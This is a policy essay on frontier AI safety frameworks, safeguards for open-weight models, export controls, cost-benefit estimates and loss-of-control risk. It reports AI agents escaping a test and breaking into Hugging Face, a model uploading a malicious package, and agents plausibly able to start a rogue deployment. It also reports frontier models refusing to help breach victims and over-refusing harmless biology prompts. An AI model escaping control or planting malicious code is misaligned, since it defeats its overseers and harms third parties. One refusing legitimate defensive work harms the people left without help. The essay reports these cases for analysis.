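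Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a comparison with other public models in the ordinary decision about whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This passage doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce that a rival's weak safeguards affected its decision, or to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision in addition to its special clause. OpenAI's safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this.

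Anthropic's policy leaves room for similar reasoning, though it has no explicit clause for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. In the 2025 version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

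If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it can still justify going ahead under its policy, partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons, even if its rivals' protections are weaker.

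### How a gap can weaken protection at the top

Under clauses like OpenAI's, one unprotected model can lead a company to weaken the safeguards on another. The company must stay more protective than its rival, but almost any filter meets that requirement when the rival is an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The main limit on weakening safeguards is therefore the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

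This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose that a frontier model would add 0.95 points of risk without safeguards and that its safeguards work perfectly. The table shows the extreme case in which the company removes them all.

| Added risk from the best unprotected rival | Refused misusers who switch to it | Added risk with the safeguards | Increase if the company removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
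| 0.95 points | All | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.95 points | Half | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.76 points | All | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 0.76 points | Half | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Removing the safeguards is harmless only if the unprotected rival is just as useful to misusers and everyone the frontier model refuses would switch to it. If half of them would give up instead, removing the safeguards doubles the added risk, even if the rival is equally capable. Nobody has measured how many misusers switch, so OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had met its own condition.

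A safeguard stops people who don't look for another model, even if unprotected models are available. Google DeepMind therefore goes too far when it writes that some safeguards would be effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

Companies could also weaken their safeguards in response to each other. If OpenAI relaxed its filters because of an open-weight model, Google DeepMind could consider those weaker filters when deciding whether to relax its own. Each company could truthfully call its own change small, so the accumulation problem would apply to safeguards as well as to releases.

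OpenAI may already be able to argue that its clause applies in biology. It treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology, and several open-weight models now have higher general scores than GPT-5, which came out a month later. But those scores alone would not meet the requirement to confirm the risk rigorously.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI decided that Astra needed stronger safeguards. This decision is only a weak test of the clause, because open-weight models that were good at hacking had not clearly reached the same level. GLM-5.3, for example, still failed against Chrome in October.

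### The case for the clauses

Safeguards can block legitimate work and use a lot of computing power, so a company should be able to drop one that no longer prevents harm. The strictest models in SecureBio's tests left more than a fifth of harmless biology prompts unanswered. A filter can keep a security team from testing its own network while criminals do the same work with an open-weight model. Constantin reports that a new monitoring system at OpenAI, designed to detect worrying activity within 30 minutes, adds about 20% to the computing needed, though its main purpose seems to be catching misbehaviour by the models themselves.

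Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, though it suits the commercial interests of any company that wants to keep releasing models.

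A clause with published conditions is probably better than an absolute promise that a company would break under pressure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Such a promise protects more if kept, but competition makes it harder to keep. OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to tell the public when it lowers its requirements, so that others can object. Google DeepMind's passage offers less of this protection.

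Rivals' behaviour can also raise standards. If Anthropic develops a model that can automate AI research, and has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make a strong safety case, it promises to match or exceed their protection and to delay its own work until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any clearly better safeguard a competitor introduces, if the cost is similar, though not necessarily to delay a release for it. A single competitor at or near that level without a strong safety case would release Anthropic from the first promise, although the policy leaves the company free to delay anyway.

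## Extending protection to open-weight models, and its costs

Developers of open-weight models can do the most to prevent misuse before release. The most durable method so far is removing dangerous text from the training data, which has worked well in small experiments on biology but much less well against hacking. After release, hosting companies and governments can still affect how many people use a model, but they can't control private copies.

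### Filtering the training data

If the developer removes dangerous text before training begins, a misuser has to supply the missing knowledge and can't simply undo the model's refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how much dangerous biology they filtered out of that text. A fast keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and an AI classifier then checked them. They report that the filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

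The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, roughly the length of 2,500 books. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

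However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, as the models did when the researchers put the missing facts in the prompt. An AI agent that can search the web may therefore find much of what the filter removed. A novice who doesn't know which papers matter would probably still get less help from a filtered model than from one trained on the subject.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to the models that matter most. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models can learn more from each document, so they might learn more from the few that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. They also note that OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss proved ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to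 tell why one filter succeeded and another failed. A developer may also discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it can mean restarting the training.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does less to stop a model from learning a niche topic within a field, or a general tendency such as rudeness. A model can presumably work out a niche topic from related material.

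In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guesses that removing virology data, or making a model unlearn it robustly, might cut the bioweapons risk from open-weight models by a factor of two or three. If everyone who misused AI relied on a model that adds 0.76 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, halving its contribution would avoid 0.38 points, a large benefit for a measure that takes 1% of the computing budget.

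But filtering the next model doesn't change the copies of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 that people already have. At first, filtering can only stop the risk from rising further, and that requires every developer of leading open-weight models to do it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a similar approach to limit its model's hacking skills in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an improved version of Kimi K3 with much more training.

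Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this extra training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security content scattered through the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model was rewarded for completing. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

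It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
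| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the data cuts, the extra training would have raised Kimi's score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts instead of 54%. An attacker would need roughly 28% more attempts, which is hardly a deterrent when a simulated network attack with this model costs about $42.

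The effect on public safety is smaller still, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash also has open weights, and an attacker who compared the two models would choose DeepSeek's. Moonshot's cuts therefore lowered the best score available from an open-weight model only from 90.5% to 85.7%. Cutting Kimi's score to zero would not have lowered that figure further, so deeper cuts by Moonshot would have been worth making only if DeepSeek made them too.

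Based on these figures, filtering seems less effective against hacking than against bioweapons. Most chatbot users never need to know how to grow a dangerous virus, so a developer can drop that subject and lose few customers. But writing an exploit takes the same understanding of code as fixing a bug. Moonshot removed the material that was plainly about security, and the model kept most of its hacking skill. To remove more of it, Moonshot would probably have had to cut ordinary programming data, and programming is one of the main things its customers pay for.

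Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing an open-weight model that extended what AI can do in cyberattacks. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's finding that the model matched Mythos 5, from June, on simulated networks is consistent with that. Moonshot also argues that defenders benefit, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review.

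Maier points out that outsiders can't check the results, because Moonshot designed and ran the test. But few developers have published scores for the same model with and without a safeguard, and the comparison is unfavorable to Moonshot. If DeepSeek and Z.ai published both scores for their own models, outsiders could tell whether a deeper cut by all three was worth attempting.

### GLM-5.3's staged release

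Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It announced the model on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings in the meantime. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and claimed its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

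Two weeks is very little time to fix so many flaws, and the delay was useful to the organisations that needed it least. At the rate of Project Glasswing's first weeks, open-source maintainers would fix about 23 in that time, while Mozilla, at its April pace, could fix nearly 200.

The release went ahead as planned, and by October researchers were using GLM-5.3 to break into current versions of Firefox. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai had acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the full model.

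Z.ai's defenders can reply that the delay allowed the company to cancel the release if its partners found something alarming, which no developer can do once a model's weights are public. But a pre-release test is only useful if a bad result would change the plan, and Z.ai had already announced the release date.

A longer delay may cost an open-weight developer less than it seems to. Z.ai opened its own paid service before it published the weights, so it could earn money from the model before other hosts could compete. OpenAI and Anthropic go further and require organisations to register permanently before using the models that are best at exploits. A developer could choose something in between, such as offering only hosted access for six months and then publishing the weights. That would give defenders roughly twice as much time as the delays discussed earlier.

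*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also argues against treating fully open and fully closed as the only choices. One intermediate option is to let only approved users download the weights. This preserves most of the research benefits, but any recipient can leak them. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted a copy for anyone to download.

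### Safeguards that survive retraining

Researchers are also trying to build refusals or ignorance so deeply into a finished model that removing them would take almost as much work as training a new one. This would help with models whose training data the developer can no longer change. Bengio and colleagues judged the approach promising but hard to achieve reliably.

Most methods for protecting open-weight models have so far failed when other researchers tried seriously to undo them. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of deleting it. Tests can also overstate a defence's strength because its designers try only some of the ways a user could modify the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one with them removed grows as models get larger. A failed safeguard therefore exposes more dangerous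 ability with each generation.

Two other ideas are further from use. One is to train a model so that its dangerous skills sit in a separate part, which the developer leaves out of the public release. Researchers have shown this only in small models. The other is to encrypt the weights so that they run only on hardware with the right key. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. Users would also need the developer's permission to run the model, which would remove most of what makes open weights attractive.

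A developer who has to choose should therefore probably spend money on filtering first, because it has held up better against retraining and can be combined with later methods as they improve.

### Hosting companies

Companies that host open-weight models for others can filter requests, check identities and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. These companies and the sites that distribute weights are the main points of control after a release, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

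Safeguards at this point cover the casual users who would never set up their own server and, unlike restrictions on the weights, leave researchers, hospitals and companies free to download the model and run it privately. They would help most against fraud and low-skilled hacking, because many people who misuse models this way want something that works at once.

Hosts rarely use this power today. None blocked GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, and someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one host that doesn't check. Like developers, hosts have little reason to act before their competitors do. A law requiring every host to check would solve this within one country, but a host abroad could still serve the people domestic hosts refuse.

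Sites that distribute model weights can remove copies modified for crime. This is hard because altered versions uploaded under a new name often omit the developer's restrictions on use.

Some people in Washington have proposed going further by holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Lawfare also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

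A rule based on a model's nationality would be worse than one based on safeguards. It would stop a company from using GLM-5.3 to summarise contracts but let a host offer an equally capable American model with no filter. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on open models, also directs policymakers towards the firms that provide access. Focusing on those firms is one of the few approaches that people on both sides of the argument could support.

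### Export controls

US export regulations don't apply to published software and technology, which limits what they can do about open-weight models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow* that the rule didn't cover published weights because of this exemption. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing a model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

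Congress could change the exception, but three problems would remain. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American export rules don't affect what Chinese companies publish. An article in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, and would do little about misuse at home. American courts might also treat publishing weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends including free speech protections in any licensing scheme from the start.

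The lawyer Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that controls can still work if they apply at the right points. Computing power is the obvious point, because developers need a great deal of it before they have any weights to publish. A rule that BIS (2026) issued in November is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country. Its main requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that a data centre with advanced American chips now needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China.

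Such a rule does nothing about existing models, but it might make Chinese developers take longer to match American ones. If it delayed dangerous help with biology by one month, it would avoid up to 0.08 percentage points of epidemic risk, based on the figures used earlier. But it may not cause any delay. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. If that is true, existing controls failed to stop a leading model. Chinese developers have also learned to train good models with much less computation.

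China could do more about its own developers than the United States can. In October 2026 it proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to create or alter malware, and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Reuters. Moonshot announced its cuts about a week later. If China applied the rule to general models with published weights, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai would all have to comply, and attackers could no longer just switch from one to another. China also has reason to hold back, because open models have won its companies users around the world.

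### The framework of November 2026

Z.ai wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It is the most detailed attempt so far to adapt closed developers' safety policies to open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release.

The central recommendation is to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer has to assume that a skilled team will remove the safeguards and share the modified model. Developers should therefore test what such a team could get the model to do with full access to its weights, and repeat the tests whenever they change how they train or release it.

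The results put a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including from modified copies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted people, or host the model without publishing it |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess |

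The boundaries also depend on how well society can cope. A model that knows a lot of virology might be red while anyone can order dangerous DNA, but yellow once suppliers screen every order. This is sensible, and it gives governments that want the benefits of open models a good reason to pay for better defences.

The framework has two weaknesses as a way of extending coverage. To spare most open development extra work, it applies only to open-weight models near the frontier in dangerous subjects, and that threshold rises as models improve. It is also voluntary, and Z.ai judges its own models. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but the example describes the order in which Z.ai gave people access, without stating which zone the model was in or what the tests found.

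Still, Z.ai had published no safety framework when it released GLM-5.2 in June. A Chinese developer has now accepted in writing that some models should not have open weights, so critics can hold it to that position.

### What restrictions would cost

The best argument for open weights in security comes from a breach at Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the American frontier models refused to help because their guardrails treated the work as hacking, Axios reports. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Guardrails that block victims as well as attackers leave the victims worse off, and victims can't wait a week for special access during an emergency.

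Closed developers could fix part of this by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. But a company then decides who counts as a defender. Organisations that compete with it, or are in countries it doesn't serve, may never get approval, though they wouldn't need approval to use a copy of an open model.

Research has a similar problem, because scientists who study what happens inside a model need its weights. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed outsiders to do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Greenblatt thinks open weights would matter much less if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. That is probably right for researchers the companies choose, but such access would not help someone who wants to check a company's claims when the company objects.

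Open weights also limit the power of a few companies. A business that builds on a closed model has to accept the developer's price and rules, and the developer can withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June. A business that uses an open-weight model can move to another host or keep its own copy. But only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading open-weight model, so openness spreads the use of AI more widely than it spreads decisions about how to build it.

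The burden on small developers depends on the measure. Filtering training data adds little to the cost of training, although somebody has to know enough biology to decide what to remove. Tests by outside experts cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so they take a larger share of the small company's budget. A university that adapts an existing model for a local language couldn't realistically repeat the original developer's tests. The EU's code of practice deals with this by treating someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks.

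Filtering also withholds knowledge from every user, including those with legitimate reasons to want it. A company that relies on refusals in a closed model can lift them for a virologist once it has checked who is asking. A model that never learned virology can't help vaccine researchers with it unless they give it the papers they need or train it further on their own data, and a well-equipped misuser could do the same.

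These costs are a strong argument against a ban but a much weaker one against moderate duties. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says this is no reason to exempt them from the requirement to reduce risk. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, testing a copy with its safeguards removed and waiting a few months before releasing the weights would preserve nearly all the benefits of open weights.

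### Greenblatt's comparison of lives and money

Greenblatt tried to quantify both sides soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. He asked whether it would be bad to release open-weight models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He compared a world with such models to one in which only closed models with good safeguards have this ability.

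Greenblatt thinks open weights at this level would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. That alone would mean a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year. His overall estimate is about 100,000 a year, which allows for a small chance of something far worse. A few early attacks might also inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. He stresses that his estimate is very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are.

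He then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic. The yearly cost is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. To justify that cost economically, open weights would have to raise world output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as a closed service. Greenblatt doubts that they raise it that much.

The answer depends heavily on the number of deaths. Righetti's comparable estimate was about 12,000 deaths a year. The two men disagree more about how deadly an epidemic would be than about how likely one is, since Righetti's figures imply a little over a million deaths in an average epidemic.

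| Estimate | Added deaths a year | Yearly cost | Share of world output needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% |
| Righetti, at Greenblatt's values | 12,000 | $12 billion to $120 billion | 0.01% to 0.1% |

With the lower figures, the economic benefit of open weights could plausibly outweigh the harm. Two of Greenblatt's assumptions also raise the estimated harm. If half of misusers can get the same help by defeating a closed model's safeguards, keeping weights closed would prevent only about half of the deaths. The estimate also covers all open-weight models at this level, so it greatly overstates what a single developer would achieve by keeping only its own weights closed.

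Greenblatt nevertheless opposes campaigns against such releases. He puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humans at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Because a takeover could kill billions, even a tiny reduction in that chance is enough to offset the 100,000 deaths a year he estimates. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by about a thousandth of a percentage point would save about that many lives in expectation.

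The same arithmetic makes the conclusion fragile, because nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction. Open weights also help people outside the big companies make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably harmful. If that effect were slightly larger than he thinks, open weights would increase deaths on both counts. He doesn't campaign for release either, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or survive and spread on their own.

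His practical advice doesn't depend on these guesses about the distant future. He says companies that release such models should at least filter out virology data, test properly for the danger and push for better screening of DNA orders. Each measure is cheap compared with even the lowest figure in the table.

### Building safer open models instead

If the United States can't stop others from publishing weights, it could try to make the best open models safer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes this as a national priority. America has a large share of the world's safety researchers and an estimated 75% of its computing capacity, so it is well placed to work out how to remove dangerous abilities and make safeguards last. Developers in other countries could then copy the methods, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology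 with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

Hedlin suggests three ways to pay for it:

- The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery.
- Federal agencies that need to adapt models or run them privately would give preference to secure American open-weight models.
- Companies with leading closed models would sell open-weight developers the right to train on their outputs.

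He also expects it to help diplomacy, because China would see a safety agreement on open-weight models as an attack on its industry if the United States had no such models of its own. In another article, Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever Washington does, so ending American development would mainly send them to Chinese ones.

The obvious objection is that releasing a safe model doesn't make a dangerous one unavailable. Businesses might well switch from GLM-5.3 to an American model of similar quality, but criminals would keep using whichever model helps them most. Subsidies could even make things worse. If the American models were more capable than any existing open model and users found a way to strip their safeguards, the government would have paid for the most capable unprotected model available. Hedlin's third proposal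 increases this risk because it passes on the abilities of closed frontier models directly.

The plan could still reduce misuse if foreign developers adopted the methods, and they have some reason to. Moonshot cut its model's hacking ability without any American law requiring it, and a filter that was cheap, public and harmless to general performance would be easy to copy. Much would depend on what the government paid for. If it paid for refusals, it would reward models like Beam and Muse Glimmer, which refuse most dangerous biology prompts until someone retrains them. It would be better to pay only for models that still lack the dangerous knowledge after independent experts have spent a fixed budget trying to restore it.

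## Loss of control and the weaker models

In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can't reliably stop it. It might break into other computers, copy itself to them, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Epidemics, cyberattacks, fraud and image abuse all need a person who wants to cause harm, but a loss of control can happen without one, so it doesn't depend on anyone switching to another model after a refusal.

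Refusals and identity checks therefore do little against this risk. Developers rely instead on alignment (training a model to do what people intend), monitoring their AI agents, and securing the weights. They need these protections long before release, because a model may escape control even when only its developer can use it.

The developer may also use that model to build the next one. If AI eventually does most of this work, each generation could arrive faster than the last, a process called recursive self-improvement. People would have less and less time to check each new model.

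Minor failures of control have already happened. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without human knowledge.

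### The case for covering only the frontier

The most direct argument for leaving weaker models alone comes from danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. It has three premises:

- Current open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to improve themselves.
- Companies behind the frontier lack the enormous computing power that such research needs.
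- The top companies' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones, and the gap is probably widening.

danielms wants governments to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open-weight models as well. If the premises hold, the risk follows the step-shaped curve described earlier, with every open-weight model below the step, and frontier-only coverage captures nearly all of the benefit. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, and discloses this at the start.

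### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on these premises is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks from August to October, METR examined Anthropic's internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to models.

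METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI assistance alone raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level.

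The estimate is shaky. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than open-ended research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

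Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. The public figures are consistent with both views, since the central estimate is 1.9 and the interval extends well to either side of 2.

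### Which premises survive

The claim about internal models is the best supported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

It is less certain whether the gap is widening, since METR's main figure compares Anthropic with its own past. Even if open-weight models stay four months behind, faster progress by the most capable models increases the difference in ability. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag is a difference of about 5 points, and at twice that pace it is about 9. But the lag in months grows only if open-weight developers speed up less than Anthropic does, and they can use AI in their research too. In December, AISI found that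 the lag in cyberattack ability had broadly held.

The first premise, that open-weight models can't improve themselves, is probably true today but may not stay true for long. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, as AISI measured for cyberattack, they will match those models between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. The real date could well be later, because AISI counted from public release and companies use their models internally before that.

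Computing power would then be the main barrier. Even a very good AI researcher has to test ideas by training models, and downloading GLM-5.3 doesn't give anyone the thousands of chips this takes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But Anthropic had a great deal of computing power throughout, so METR's finding is little evidence that computing power would matter less to a newcomer than danielms thinks.

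Unlike the people who download their models, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek already have enough chips to train models that come within months of the frontier, and each can use its latest model to help build the next. The computing premise is therefore a good reason not to worry about self-improvement by ordinary users of open-weight models, but a much weaker reason to exempt the companies that build them.

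A loss of control doesn't require self-improvement either. Mythos 5 has already attacked a real software library, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it in AISI's simulated network attacks. Anyone with suitable servers can now run a model with about the same hacking skill, and they may not monitor it at all. An agent inside Anthropic would have to steal its own weights before it could run elsewhere, whereas Kimi's weights are already public. A runaway copy would still need expensive hardware, and its owner or a hosting company could usually switch it off, so incidents at this level are likely to be damaging but not catastrophic.

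### When weaker models catch up

The opposing case is that open-weight models match the abilities of the most capable models within months, and nobody can recall them. A February 2026 essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that Anthropic could keep perfect control of Claude without making anyone safer from open models that other people run with few or no precautions.

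The essay quotes an earlier reply to a similar criticism by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. He expected that by the time a minor lab published a model as capable as the best of early 2027, perhaps in 2028, far more capable closed systems would be able to find and stop anyone using it dangerously. The essay objects that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could impose alone and few AI leaders would defend in public.

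*Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends much the same position with less dramatic assumptions. Closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If their developers learn to align them, the closed models will have six months to warn people about the coming open models and help them prepare. If the developers don't, the big companies never had the danger under control, and open models didn't cause the problem.

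This is a strong argument for working on the frontier first, but a weaker one for stopping there, because it leaves out a likely intermediate case. Closed developers might be able to keep control of their models only by going slowly, with long tests and human review at every stage. Their models would then be safe but not powerful enough to police everyone else's, and the slower they went, the sooner less careful developers would catch up. Success at the frontier would then make the weaker models matter more, as better safeguards against misuse also do.

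Once other developers catch up, AI assistance could also shorten the time left before one of them reaches a dangerous ability. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, notes that existing models already speed up work on their successors. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous ability should therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. If a pause lets every developer reach 80%, one that breaks the rules can cover the rest quickly. A pause at a lower level leaves more time to notice a violation, but it has to bind many more developers.

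### What outsiders learn from open models

Restricting weaker models would also hinder outside safety research, which Greenblatt thought might be valuable enough to offset even a large number of deaths from bioweapons. METR could study Anthropic's internal models only because Anthropic agreed, and it could publish only what Anthropic allowed. A university group with an open-weight model can repeat another team's tests and publish everything, including results that embarrass the developer.

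Open models are less helpful for studying the newest problems. A researcher with a downloaded copy can look for signs that a model deceives its users, but can't observe thousands of agents running on a stronger model and doing research inside a company. Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff are currently the only outsiders who can do that.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). Anthropic was speeding up at the time, as METR's assessment later showed. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had begun to act on this call (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

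Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

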